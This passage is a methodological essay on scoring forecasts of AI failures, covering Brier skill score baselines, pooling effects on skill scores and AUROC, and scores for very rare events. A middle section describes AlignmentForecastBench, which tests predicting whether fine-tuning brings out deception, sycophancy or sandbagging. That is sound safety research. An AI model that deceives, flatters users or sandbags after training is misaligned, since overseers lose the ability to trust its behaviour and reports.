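Always forecasting zero gives a Brier score equal to the base rate q, while always forecasting the base rate gives q(1 − q). The base-rate forecast's skill over always-zero is exactly q, so when failures are rare, always forecasting zero is almost as hard to beat on the Brier score as forecasting the base rate.

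Always forecasting 50% is a far weaker baseline than the base rate when failures are rare. Its Brier score is always 0.25, so if a fraction q of cases fail, a forecaster who only states the base rate has a skill of 1 − 4q(1 − q) against it. That skill is 0 when half the cases fail, 0.31 when 22% fail and 0.96 when 1% fail.

Forecasting papers still use 50% as a baseline. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tests language models on 449 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It sets the naive baseline at 50% accuracy, because each question has two possible answers, and also shows the score of a constant 50% forecast for comparison.

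In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 40% of the 300 questions used to test five models resolved "yes". Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time, and the models were right 64% to 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Brier score, 0.227, which is a skill of 0.09 against always forecasting 50% but only 0.057 against always forecasting the base rate. The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433, worse than either baseline.

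### Pooled rates and groups that differ

The usual baseline for a Brier skill score is a single pooled rate, which is fair when nothing visible beforehand separates risky cases from safe ones. If cases can be sorted beforehand into riskier and safer groups, a forecaster can beat the pooled rate just by knowing which group a case belongs to.

*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) demonstrates this with an imaginary planet that is all ocean except for two small islands. Each island's weather is random from day to day, so the best possible forecast is that island's long-run odds. Daily temperatures average +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the event to forecast is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each island. They drew the forecasts from the same distribution as the island's weather but independently of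 it, so the forecasts held no information about any particular day.

The skill should be zero for every α, but the Brier skill score (BSS) rose as the two islands' climates moved apart, because the pooled base rate stayed at 50%. When α is 2, the temperature is above zero on 98% of days on the warm island and 2% of days on the cool one. A forecast that only states those base rates gets a BSS of about 0.91 against the pooled 50%.

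The skill score is calculated correctly here, but it rewards knowing which island is warm, which anyone could look up. Whether the forecaster deserves credit for that depends on whether they had to work it out.

The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs give the agent administrator access, and 20 of those fail. Of the other 900 runs, 9 fail. The pooled base rate is 2.9%, and the group rates are 20% and 1%. Here are four forecasts:

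| Forecast | Brier score | BSS against the pooled rate | BSS against the group rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% for every run | 0.0282 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 20% with access, 1% without | 0.0249 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 30% with access, 1% without | 0.0259 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| 50% for 20 runs with access (10 fail), 12.5% for the other 80 (10 fail), 1% without access | 0.0227 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The forecaster who says 30% overstates the danger of administrator access and can't tell which runs with that access are riskier, but still has positive skill against the pooled rate. Only the last forecaster can pick out risky runs within a group. More than half of that forecaster's skill of 0.20 comes from the difference between the groups.

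This bonus is the resolution gained from knowing the groups, which is 0.00325 here. Dividing it by the outcome variance of 0.02816 gives 0.12, the skill that any forecaster gets by stating the group rates.

Hamill and Juras propose two ways to remove the bonus. One is to compute a single BSS against a baseline that uses each group's own rate, as in the table's last column. The other is to compute a BSS for each group and average them, weighting each group by its number of cases. The two methods can give very different scores. The last forecaster in the table has a BSS of 0.14 on the runs with administrator access, which are a tenth of the total, and 0 on the rest. Its weighted average is 0.014, while the first method gives 0.09.

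Hamill and Juras show why someone might want the average. In another simulation, forecasts are useless on one island and good on the other. As temperatures on the island with good forecasts become more variable, the pooled score moves towards that island's score, even though the forecasts there track the weather just as closely as before. A single BSS gives more weight to groups whose outcomes are more uncertain, even if the baseline uses group rates.

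For rare failures, a bigger problem than that weighting is usually having too few failures to calculate a reliable BSS for each group. If a group has no failures, its base-rate forecast has a Brier score of zero, so calculating its BSS would require dividing by zero. If it has only one or two, its BSS is very unstable. A single BSS for all groups, measured against each group's own base rate, avoids these problems and gives most weight to the groups where failures happen. The registration should say which method the evaluator will use.

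The effect can be large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of American rain forecasts with the equitable threat score, the formula that gave Gilbert 0.216 on Finley's tornado table. The forecasts scored about 0.415 with the whole country pooled. When they sorted locations into six classes by how often it rains there and averaged the classes' scores, the result was about 0.28. They recommend first scoring the base-rate forecasts the same way, to confirm that their skill is zero.

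### The same problem in ranking scores

Studies of AI failure often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every failure ranks above every non-failure, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so calibration has no effect on it.

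Pooling inflates AUROC as well. In the example above, the forecaster who states 20% and 1% has a pooled AUROC of 0.80, although the AUROC within each group is 0.5 because every run in a group has the same forecast.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report a case in which one agent attempted each of two programming tasks ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Forecasting a 10% chance of failure for every attempt at the easy task and a 90% chance for every attempt at the hard one gives an AUROC of 0.900 over the 20 runs, but 0.500 within either task. In a collection of 80,036 coding runs, using each model's failure rate on each task as the forecast gives an AUROC of 0.945 overall and, again, 0.500 within a task. In every collection they examined, over 99.9% of the pairs that AUROC compares came from different tasks or different models.

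Much of a monitor's apparent skill can come from task difficulty. In the same collection, a predictor that read the first five turns of each run had an AUROC of 0.686 overall but 0.543 among runs by the same model on the same task.

Which number to use depends on the decision. A developer choosing which tasks to give an agent benefits from knowing which tasks are hard, but one deciding whether to stop a run has already chosen the task and needs to know whether this attempt is going badly. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs early helped only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, whereas early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

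### How finely to divide the cases

Dividing the cases further can make the baseline stronger, as long as each group has enough past cases to give a reliable rate. The 300 prediction-market questions show the problem with groups that are too small. They fall into 13 categories. Leaving aside categories of three questions or fewer, "yes" rates range from 12.5% for financial questions to 60% for questions about companies. Giving every question its category's rate would have scored 0.224, slightly better than the 0.227 of Claude Opus 4.5, the only model with positive skill against the pooled rate.

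But this baseline uses the outcomes it is supposed to predict. There were only eight financial questions, so each outcome has a large influence on its own forecast. If the rate for each question comes only from the other questions in its category, the score worsens to 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.24 from always saying 40%. To serve as a baseline, the category rates would need to come from a larger set of earlier questions. Uncertainty in a rate based on a few failures affects every baseline in the ladder except always-zero and always-50%.

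A coarser division worked better in another study of prediction markets. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) drew 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and asked six language models for probabilities, without letting them search. Because a model may remember how older questions turned out, they separated questions resolved by the end of 2024 from those resolved on or after 30 June 2025. Each group's own base rate served as its baseline.

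On the later questions, the base rate scored about 0.216 and the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, for a BSS of 0.11 to 0.15. The larger of two older Qwen models was statistically indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller one was worse, with a BSS of −0.08. Li and colleagues calculated these rates from the same outcomes they were scoring, but this makes almost no difference when a single rate is based on more than a thousand questions.

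Separate base rates also change the comparison between periods. The BSS for Claude Opus fell from 0.11 on the earlier questions to 0.10 on the later ones, which covered events it could not have memorised, even though its Brier score improved from 0.207 to 0.193. The later questions were more lopsided, which lowered the outcome variance from 0.233 to 0.215.

Li and colleagues did not divide the baseline by topic, so some of the Claude models' skill may come from knowing that some kinds of question resolve "yes" more often than others. This also makes it harder to interpret their finding that scores vary far more between topics than between versions of Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather questions and 0.195 on sports. Weather may be easier for the model to forecast, or its questions may just have more one-sided outcomes, and distinguishing these explanations requires a base rate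 for each topic.

### Last period's rate

If a failure's frequency changes over time, its long-run average may be out of date, and the most recent rate is a natural alternative. Meteorologists call this persistence. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, notes that skill scores usually use one or the other as the naive forecast, and also considers a weighted combination of the two.

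Last period's rate is a fair baseline if the population, failure definition and grader have all stayed the same. It suits a forecast about a new version of an existing system. Williams and colleagues used it for OpenAI's models, where the previous model's rate was hard to beat.

Beating last period's rate shows that the forecaster foresaw a change, but when failures are rare, that foresight barely improves the Brier score of case forecasts. Suppose the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%. A forecaster who still gives every case 1% has an expected score of 0.0197, and one who foresaw the doubling and gives every case 2% has an expected score of 0.0196. Perfect foresight of the new rate therefore gives a Brier skill score of only 0.005 against last period's rate. An evaluator who cares about changes in the rate should ask for forecasts of the rate and score those.

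### A small model on cheap features

The most demanding baseline in the series is a simple statistical model fitted to past cases, using features that are very easy to collect. Any evaluation of a forecaster that uses a lot of compute, such as one that has a language model read every step of a run, should include it.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language-model agent to state, at each step of a task, how confident it was that it would succeed. The agent worked in three simulated environments: household chores, a text adventure and an online shop. After training, its confidence had AUROCs of 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850 respectively, up from near chance. A model that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the agent in the first two environments.

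Training gave the agent's confidence some predictive value beyond step number and output length. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that those two features could explain, the remainder still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811. The same procedure left the untrained agent near chance. But in the first two environments, the two features alone were a better guide than the agent's confidence.

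A direct way to measure what a forecast adds is to fit the baseline model with and without it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this for 6,727 runs by 17 AI models. About 58% of the runs failed, so forecasting that pooled rate for every run would give a Brier score of about 0.243.

| Information used | Brier score | BSS against the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| The current run only | 0.211 | 0.13 |
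| How often the same model's other attempts at the task failed | 0.103 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.103 | 0.58 |

Forecasts based on the current run have respectable skill against the pooled rate. Adding the current run to the record of other attempts does not improve the Brier score, but it slightly improves the log score, from 0.350 to 0.340.

### Forecasting misalignment before training

AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark published in September 2026, has enough detail to run one forecaster against most of the ladder. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can have unexpected side effects. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on data with one narrow flaw starts to misbehave more broadly. Developers usually discover this by auditing the model after training. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* to test whether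 anyone can predict it beforehand.

Each case combines a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, and the forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will bring out the failure. The benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions. They cover 17 models and 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below capability). The 32 datasets are of three kinds:

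- 10 in which the assistant's answers subtly show one particular failure, such as sycophantic business advice;
- 6 of harmless questions and answers;
- 16 made from two real training collections, most with flawed examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

Chen and colleagues measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions that each have one misaligned answer, sampling 20 responses per question before and after training. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose misaligned answers more often after training, by a margin that was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after harmless training. They describe these questions as a proxy for how a model behaves in open-ended use.

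To imitate forecasting for a new and stronger model, they held out the five most capable models and nine datasets. This gave 426 test cases, of which 95 (22.3%) emerged. The cases come from only 27 fine-tuned models, so they amount to far fewer than 426 independent tests. The training cases came from the 12 weaker models and 20 other datasets. Of the 2,336 used to fit the best forecaster, 574 (24.6%) emerged.

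Chen and colleagues gave a leading language model 100 examples from the dataset and asked it for a probability, which produced AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Asking the target model to forecast its own behaviour gave an AUROC of 0.448, below chance. Showing the forecaster what had happened to weaker models trained on the same data raised the AUROC to 0.72–0.76. The researchers also fine-tuned Inkling, a model with publicly available weights, on the training cases.

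Their best forecaster breaks the problem into parts. One language model samples the dataset, searches it and writes a short report on any patterns that might corrupt a model. Another reads the report and rates how coherently the data pushes towards each failure mode. Logistic regression, a standard method for turning a weighted sum into a probability, then combines four numbers:

- how often this failure mode emerged in the training cases;
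- the rating for this failure mode;
- the dataset's highest rating for any failure mode, as a measure of how broadly it might corrupt the model;
- how often the target model chose misaligned answers for this failure mode before fine-tuning.

This forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134, the best of all the methods. Here is that score against the ladder:

| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | BSS of the best forecaster |
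|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.46 |
| Always zero | 0.223 | 0.40 |
| Pooled rate, 22.3% | 0.173 | 0.23 |
| Each failure mode's rate in the training cases | 0.153 | 0.12 |
| Failure mode's rate and the target model's earlier behaviour, without reading the dataset | 0.148 | 0.09 |

The pooled rate of 22.3% comes from the test cases, so no forecaster could have known it. The training rate of 24.6% was available beforehand and would have scored 0.174, which also gives a BSS of 0.23. Chen and colleagues compare their methods with seven simple baselines, including always-50% and each failure mode's own rate, but none of the seven is a single pooled rate.

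The BSS of 0.46 against an always-50% baseline falls by half when the baseline is the pooled rate, and by more than half of the remainder when the baseline uses everything except the dataset. The last row is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to pay for a language model to read the data, but it is uncertain. One version of the forecaster, without the rating for the specific failure mode, scored 0.133, for a BSS of 0.10. The table in which Chen and colleagues make this comparison gives 0.140 for the full forecaster instead of 0.134, which would make the BSS only 0.05.

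The failure mode's base rate improved the forecasts more than reading the dataset did. Removing everything learned from the dataset worsened the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.148, while removing the base rate worsened it to 0.165.

### Which other forecasters beat the pooled rate

Chen and colleagues report Brier scores for four other forecasters, all of them better than 0.25:

| Forecaster | Brier score | BSS against always-50% | BSS against the pooled rate |
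|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, fine-tuned on outcomes | 0.165 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on its own reasoning | 0.177 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Inkling, not fine-tuned | 0.190 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers as the best forecaster | 0.206 | 0.18 | −0.19 |

Only the first beats the pooled rate, and none beats the separate rates for each failure mode, which scored 0.153. The version of Inkling trained on its own reasoning learned from a distorted base rate because Chen and colleagues kept only the reasoning that had led to a reasonably accurate forecast. Inkling tended to underestimate the risk, so this filter discarded most of the cases in which a failure emerged. Those cases made up 12% of the remaining data, compared with about 25% of the original data.

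GPT-5.6 Sol has the worst Brier score in the table, but it ranked the cases almost as well as the best forecaster (AUROC 0.785 against 0.801). It assigned them the wrong probabilities, so most of its poor score is calibration error. Recalibrating its forecasts on the training cases would probably bring its score close to the best forecaster's.

### Base rates within a failure mode

Forecasting each case with its failure mode's base rate gives an AUROC of 0.713 on the test cases, higher than any language model achieved when simply asked for a forecast. But this score comes entirely from knowing that some failure modes emerge more often than others. Within a single failure mode, every dataset gets the same forecast, so the AUROC is 0.500.

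A developer screening datasets for one particular failure therefore learns nothing from these base rates, but reading the data helps. Within a failure mode, the full forecaster has an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.700 for the forecaster that never reads the dataset.

The result is different for a developer who has already chosen a dataset and wants to know which failures to look for. Among cases that share a dataset, both forecasters have an AUROC of 0.841, so reading the data does not improve the ranking. Reporting only the pooled AUROCs, 0.736 and 0.797, would hide the fact that the gain exists for only one of these two decisions.

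### Stricter labels and an unchanged skill score

Chen and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on very small changes in behaviour, which might be noise, by re-scoring the forecaster after requiring misaligned answers to rise by at least one or two percentage points. In a separate check, they removed a test dataset that had been wrongly included in the calculation of the "usual drift" threshold, and eight more cases then counted as failures.

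| Rule for counting a failure | Failures among 426 cases | Forecaster's Brier score | Pooled rate's Brier score | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 95 | 0.134 | 0.173 | 0.23 |
| Rise of at least 1 point | 90 | 0.132 | 0.167 | 0.21 |
| Rise of at least 2 points | 81 | 0.118 | 0.154 | 0.23 |
| Corrected threshold | 103 | 0.140 | 0.183 | 0.24 |

The two-point rule cuts the Brier score by 12%, from 0.134 to 0.118, mostly because it lowers the share of cases that count as failures from 22% to 19%. The pooled forecast's score improves almost as much, so the Brier skill score (BSS) rises only from 0.227 to 0.234. The corrected threshold makes the Brier score worse but raises the BSS slightly, because the extra failures worsen the pooled forecast's score by a larger proportion.

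## Choosing a score when failures are very rare

The Brier score works well when a fifth of the cases fail, as they did in AlignmentForecastBench. When one case in a thousand fails, it gives almost the same score to a good forecast and to one that is wrong by a factor of ten. Other proper scores distinguish these forecasts better, but each penalizes some mistakes heavily and others hardly at all, so an evaluator has to decide which mistakes matter before choosing a score.

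### How the Brier score loses sensitivity

If a case fails with probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is the penalty for a wrong forecast. When p and q are both small, this penalty is the square of a small number, while the first term is roughly q.

If q is 1 in 1,000, the first term is 0.000999. A forecast of 1%, ten times too high, adds 0.000081, for a BSS of −0.08. A forecast of 0.01%, ten times too low, adds 0.00000081, for a BSS of −0.0008. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, even a tenfold overestimate has a BSS of only −0.0008.

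The same arithmetic distorts any average over common and rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% for each coin flip, and averages 0.125. Another gives the base rate for each rare event but averages 0.15 rather than 0.25 on the coin flips, for an overall average of about 0.10. Always stating the base rates would average 0.149, so the first forecaster's skill score is 0.16, about half the second's 0.34.

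If the rare events had a base rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, predicting all 50 perfectly would improve the Brier score only about as much as sorting the coin flips into a group that comes up "yes" 53% of the time and a group that does so 47% of the time. A single Brier score averaged over many kinds of AI failure therefore mostly measures how well the common kinds were forecast.

Rounding a forecast down to zero also adds very little to the expected Brier penalty. If the true probability is q, forecasting zero adds q² and forecasting p adds (p − q)², so zero scores better on average whenever p is more than twice q. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, using a true probability of 0.1%, roughly the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck.

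Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the score because of cases like these. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecast of zero scores better on average than a forecast of 1/4, even though it calls a fairly common event impossible. If the event happens one time in 1,000, zero scores better than 1/400. Jewson concedes that this argument appeals to intuition and is not a proof. The intuition is good when someone will act on the forecast, because a developer who believes the zero takes no precautions, while one who believes 1/400 takes slightly too many.

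### The log score and the Itakura–Saito loss

The log score charges −ln p when the failure happens and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. Its expected cost, over and above what an honest forecast would pay, is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

When both probabilities are small, the expected log-score penalty for forecasting p when the true probability is q is very nearly q ln(q/p) + p − q. For a given ratio of p to q, this penalty is proportional to q. The unavoidable part of the log score also shrinks roughly in proportion to q, so the penalty for a bad forecast remains noticeable relative to it.

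In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small language model would produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word). The true probabilities were even smaller, between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They chose the Itakura–Saito loss, q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, which depends only on q/p, the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. A tenfold error therefore gets the same penalty at one in a billion as at one in 100,000.

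Here is what a tenfold error costs under each, on average, when q is small:

| Loss | Overestimate, p = 10q | Underestimate, p = q/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 81q² | 0.81q² |
| Log score | 6.7q | 1.4q |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.4 | 6.7 |

In the middle row, the tenfold overestimate raises the average log-score penalty over all cases almost five times as much as the tenfold underestimate does. This contradicts a common belief about the log score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the usual account, that the score harshly penalises an expert who assigned an extremely low probability to what then happened. That is true of the single case that fails, but not of the average over all cases.

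Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs fail. Under the log score, a forecast of 1% is penalized about 0.009 more than a forecast of 0.1% on each of the 9,990 successful runs, or 90 in total, and 23 less on the ten failures, for a net penalty of 67. A forecast of 0.01% is penalized 23 more on the failures and 9 less on the successes, for a net penalty of 14. An underestimate has to be wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 before its expected penalty matches that of a tenfold overestimate. The penalty becomes infinite only if the forecast is zero and a failure occurs.

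Even so, the log score is far more sensitive than the Brier score. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the tenfold overestimate has a skill of −0.85 on the log score against −0.08 on the Brier score, and the underestimate has −0.18 against −0.0008. The log score also nearly eliminates the gap between the two forecasters in the mixed set of questions. If the second forecaster makes well-calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18% on the coin flips, the two forecasters average 0.347 and 0.335.

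### How a score weights decisions

These differences arise because the scores give weight to different decisions. Suppose a developer must choose which agent runs to have a person review. If a review costs a hundredth as much as a missed failure, reviewing is worthwhile for any run with more than a 1% chance of failing. That ratio of costs is the decision threshold, t. On a convenient scale, an unnecessary review costs t and a missed failure costs 1 − t.

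A forecast can therefore face a separate test at each threshold, and a proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted total of these tests. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) sets out the formula:

score = ∫₀¹ w(t) L(t) dt,

where L(t) is 1 − t if the case fails and p is below t, t if the case succeeds and p is at least t, and 0 otherwise. The weight w(t) is what distinguishes one score from another. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists it as 2 at every threshold for the Brier score and 1/[t(1 − t)] for the log score. The Brier case is easy to check: for a failure, the integral of 2(1 − t) from p to 1 is (1 − p)².

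The Brier score puts 1% of its weight on decision thresholds below 1%, where most decisions about very rare failures lie. The log score gives thresholds between 0.1% and 1% about as much weight as those between 1% and 10%. Accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold, so it reveals little about failures whose probability never reaches 50%.

The formula also gives the expected loss from an inaccurate forecast. The forecast leads to a wrong decision only at thresholds t between p and q, and the expected loss at each one is |t − q|. Adding up |t − q| w(t) over those thresholds gives (p − q)² for the Brier score and the expression above for the log score.

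An evaluator who knows roughly how bad a failure would be can average over only the plausible thresholds instead of all of them. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff et al., 2025) derives versions of the Brier and log scores that do this, in response to medical statisticians who complained that the Brier score counts thresholds no clinician would use.

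The range can change how a forecaster is judged. In the invented example of 1,000 agent runs with four forecasters, if a missed failure costs between 20 and 1,000 times as much as a review, the threshold is between 0.1% and 5%.

| Forecast | BSS | Skill on the log score | Skill on the Brier score for thresholds of 0.1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every run | −0.01 | minus infinity | −0.09 |
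| 1% for every run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% for 20 runs, 0.4% for 980 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 60% for the same 20 runs, 0.4% for 980 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The last two forecasters have very different ordinary Brier scores but tie over the restricted range, because at any threshold up to 5% they send the same 20 runs to review. The restricted score is the same whether or not the 60% was an exaggeration, so it would be a poor choice if someone later used the forecasts for a different decision, such as whether to cancel a run.

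### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

The Itakura–Saito loss corresponds to a weight of 1/t², which grows so quickly near zero that an estimate of exactly zero receives an infinite loss. Many of Wu and Hilton's estimation methods return zero, so they rescaled each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator outside the laboratory wouldn't have those probabilities.

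Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a more flexible loss, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. (A Bregman divergence is the expected cost, under a proper score, of stating p when the truth is q.) Its weight is

w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α).

The parameter α controls how fast the weight rises as t approaches zero, and ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the weight finite at zero. With ε set to 0, an α of 0 gives half the squared error and an α of 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. An α of 1 comes very close to the log score when probabilities are small, because t(1 − t) is then almost equal to t.

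The balance point is α = 1.5, where overestimating and underestimating by the same factor cost the same. Below it overestimates cost more, and above it underestimates do:

| α | Cost of a tenfold underestimate divided by cost of a tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.01 |
| 1 (close to the log score) | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 4.8 |
| 3 | 100 |

A safety team can choose α by naming the smallest error it cares about, deciding how many times worse it is to underestimate by that much than to overestimate, and solving for α. For example, if a tenfold underestimate is ten times as bad as a tenfold overestimate, α is about 2.25. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

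Multiplying each penalty by q^(α − 2) makes a given relative error count about equally however rare the event is. At α = 1.5, the penalty for a tenfold error is then about 3.0 whatever the true probability. An optional second weight makes the rarest events count for more.

An estimate of zero now has a finite penalty, but its size depends on the evaluator's choice of ε. Parulekar and Liu used ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹² at α = 1.5, which makes the penalty for a zero about 30 when the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 when it is one in 100,000. Cutting ε to a quarter roughly doubles these penalties. However, the ranking of their methods stayed the same as they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

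Changing α altered the ranking when Parulekar and Liu compared their method for estimating tiny probabilities with one of Wu and Hilton's that tends to overestimate. At α = 1.5, their method had the lower loss on two of three small language models and tied on the third. At α = 2, Wu and Hilton's method did better, because that setting penalizes overestimates only lightly. An evaluator who chooses α after seeing the estimates can therefore choose which method ranks first, so α belongs in the registration.

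The evidence is narrow. The models had only one, two or four layers and were far smaller than any commercial system, and the probabilities treated as true were themselves estimates from about 4.3 billion samples. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times in that many samples, so the estimate of its probability would have a relative standard error of 48%.

### When only outcomes are visible

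Computing the SPB loss requires the true probability, so it can be used only where somebody can run a model billions of times. An evaluator of deployed agents sees only which runs failed. The threshold formula avoids this problem because L(t) depends only on the forecast and the outcome. With the SPB weight, the formula gives a score for individual cases, and a forecast's expected score exceeds that of an honest forecast by exactly the SPB loss. The multiplier q^(α − 2) also depends on the true probability, but a rate registered beforehand for each type of failure can be used instead.

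The Itakura–Saito loss has a version that can be computed from outcomes, ln p + y/p, where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Its expected value, ln p + q/p, is lowest at p = q. At any other p, it exceeds that minimum by q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

When forecasts are scored against observed outcomes, the choice of score determines how many failures must occur before the higher of two forecasts scores better. Suppose one forecaster predicts that 1 run in 1,000 will fail, another predicts 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator observes 10,000 runs.

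| Score | Failures needed for "1 in 1,000" to win |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 6 |
| Log score | 4 |
| SPB weight with α = 1.5 | 4 |
| Itakura–Saito | 3 |

Suppose one forecast puts the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and 5 of 10,000 runs fail. The first forecast is too high by a factor of two and the second is too low by a factor of five, yet the second gets the better Brier score. This is because the Brier score depends on the difference between the forecast and the observed rate, which is 0.0005 for the first forecast and 0.0004 for the second.

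Steeper weights make a score more sensitive to mislabelled outcomes. If a forecaster gives a run a one-in-a-million chance of failing and the grader records a failure, that adds about 1 to the Brier total, 13.8 to the log total and a million to the Itakura–Saito total, even if the run actually succeeded. The Itakura–Saito score is therefore usable only when people have checked every recorded failure, and perhaps not even then.

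### The case for keeping the Brier score

The Brier score for a single case is at most 1, so no single surprise can decide a comparison. In the example of 1,000 runs, suppose the forecaster who said 30% for the flagged runs had given one of the unflagged failures a chance of one in a trillion instead of 0.4%. The log score would rise from 0.038 to 0.060, worse than the 0.056 for forecasting 1% on every run, while the Brier score would stay at 0.0082. The log score's ranking is fair if the forecaster really would have bet on one in a trillion, and much less so if a language model produced the number carelessly or the failure was a false alarm.

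The log score is also not much better than the Brier score at separating two constant forecasts. Serafini and colleagues took 10,000 map cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and compared the correct forecast with one a third as large. They declared a winner only when a 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. The correct forecast won 21% of the time on the Brier score and 30% on the log score, and otherwise the result was almost always undecided. When both forecasts are constant, the number of events is the only evidence for choosing between them, whichever score is used.

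The rarity of failures also limits Jewson's remedy, which is to use the likelihood, whose logarithm is the log score. Jewson writes that in the first example the likelihood favours the forecast of 1/4 over zero in every sample, but that holds only if the event occurs at least once. If it never occurs, the forecast of zero gets a perfect score. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 90% of samples of 100 cases contain no failures, and in all of those a forecast of zero gets the best log score too.

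Evaluators sometimes avoid infinite log scores by setting a floor, but the obvious way of doing this makes the score improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, proves this for a log score that replaces the probability given to the actual outcome with 0.001 whenever it is lower. With that floor, someone who believes the chance of failure is below about 0.27% gets the best expected score by stating zero, because a forecast of zero earns a perfect score on every success and only a limited penalty for a failure.

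The safe alternative is to raise any forecast below 0.1% to that floor before scoring it, whether the AI succeeds or fails. Forecasters then can't improve their expected score by misreporting their true probability, though the score can't distinguish between forecasts below the floor.

### Objections to the skill-score ratio

Dividing a score by the baseline's score makes it easier to interpret but can undermine the incentive to forecast honestly. The risk is greatest when an evaluator computes a skill score for each case, 1 − (p − y)²/(b − y)² for a baseline b, and averages the results. *Kairosis* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, notes that such a score is strictly proper for yes-or-no events only if the baseline is 50%.

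The distortion is large at low base rates. With a baseline of 1%, the divisor is 0.98 for a failure and 0.0001 for a success, so the same error counts nearly 10,000 times as much on a success as on a failure. A forecaster gets the best expected score by multiplying the odds they believe by the square of the baseline's odds. A forecaster who believes 1% would therefore state about one in a million, and one who believes 30% would state 0.004%.

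Averaging the scores before dividing is much safer, but in small samples forecasters still have some incentive to misreport unless the evaluator fixes the divisor beforehand at b(1 − b). Suppose there are 100 runs, and the forecaster's belief and the baseline are both 1%. In 37% of such samples nothing fails, and the divisor is so small that these samples dominate the expected score. The forecaster then does best by reporting 0.017% instead of 1%. With 1,000 runs, the best report is about 0.9%.

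The objection doesn't apply to every skill score. *FutureSim* proves that its skill score is strictly proper on each question. This is possible because the reference, an agent that abstains, gets the same score whatever the outcome.

Earthquake researchers found a related problem with the parimutuel gambling score, which they had used in real forecasting experiments. Under this score, forecasters stake their probabilities against each other and share the pot. Serafini and colleagues show that ranking forecasters by their winnings against a fixed reference is improper. In their simulation, the true probability was 0.1% and the reference was 0.5%. A forecast of a third of the true probability scored best 33% of the time, and the correct forecast almost never did.

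Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, makes three further criticisms. One is that the ratio measures progress towards a perfect score that nobody can reach. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows that even a forecaster who knows the true probability of every case gets a BSS equal to the average true probability among the cases that fail minus the average among those that don't. If the 20 flagged runs in the invented example really had a 30% chance of failing and the others 0.4%, that difference is 0.17, so the forecaster who scored 0.17 could not have expected to do better.

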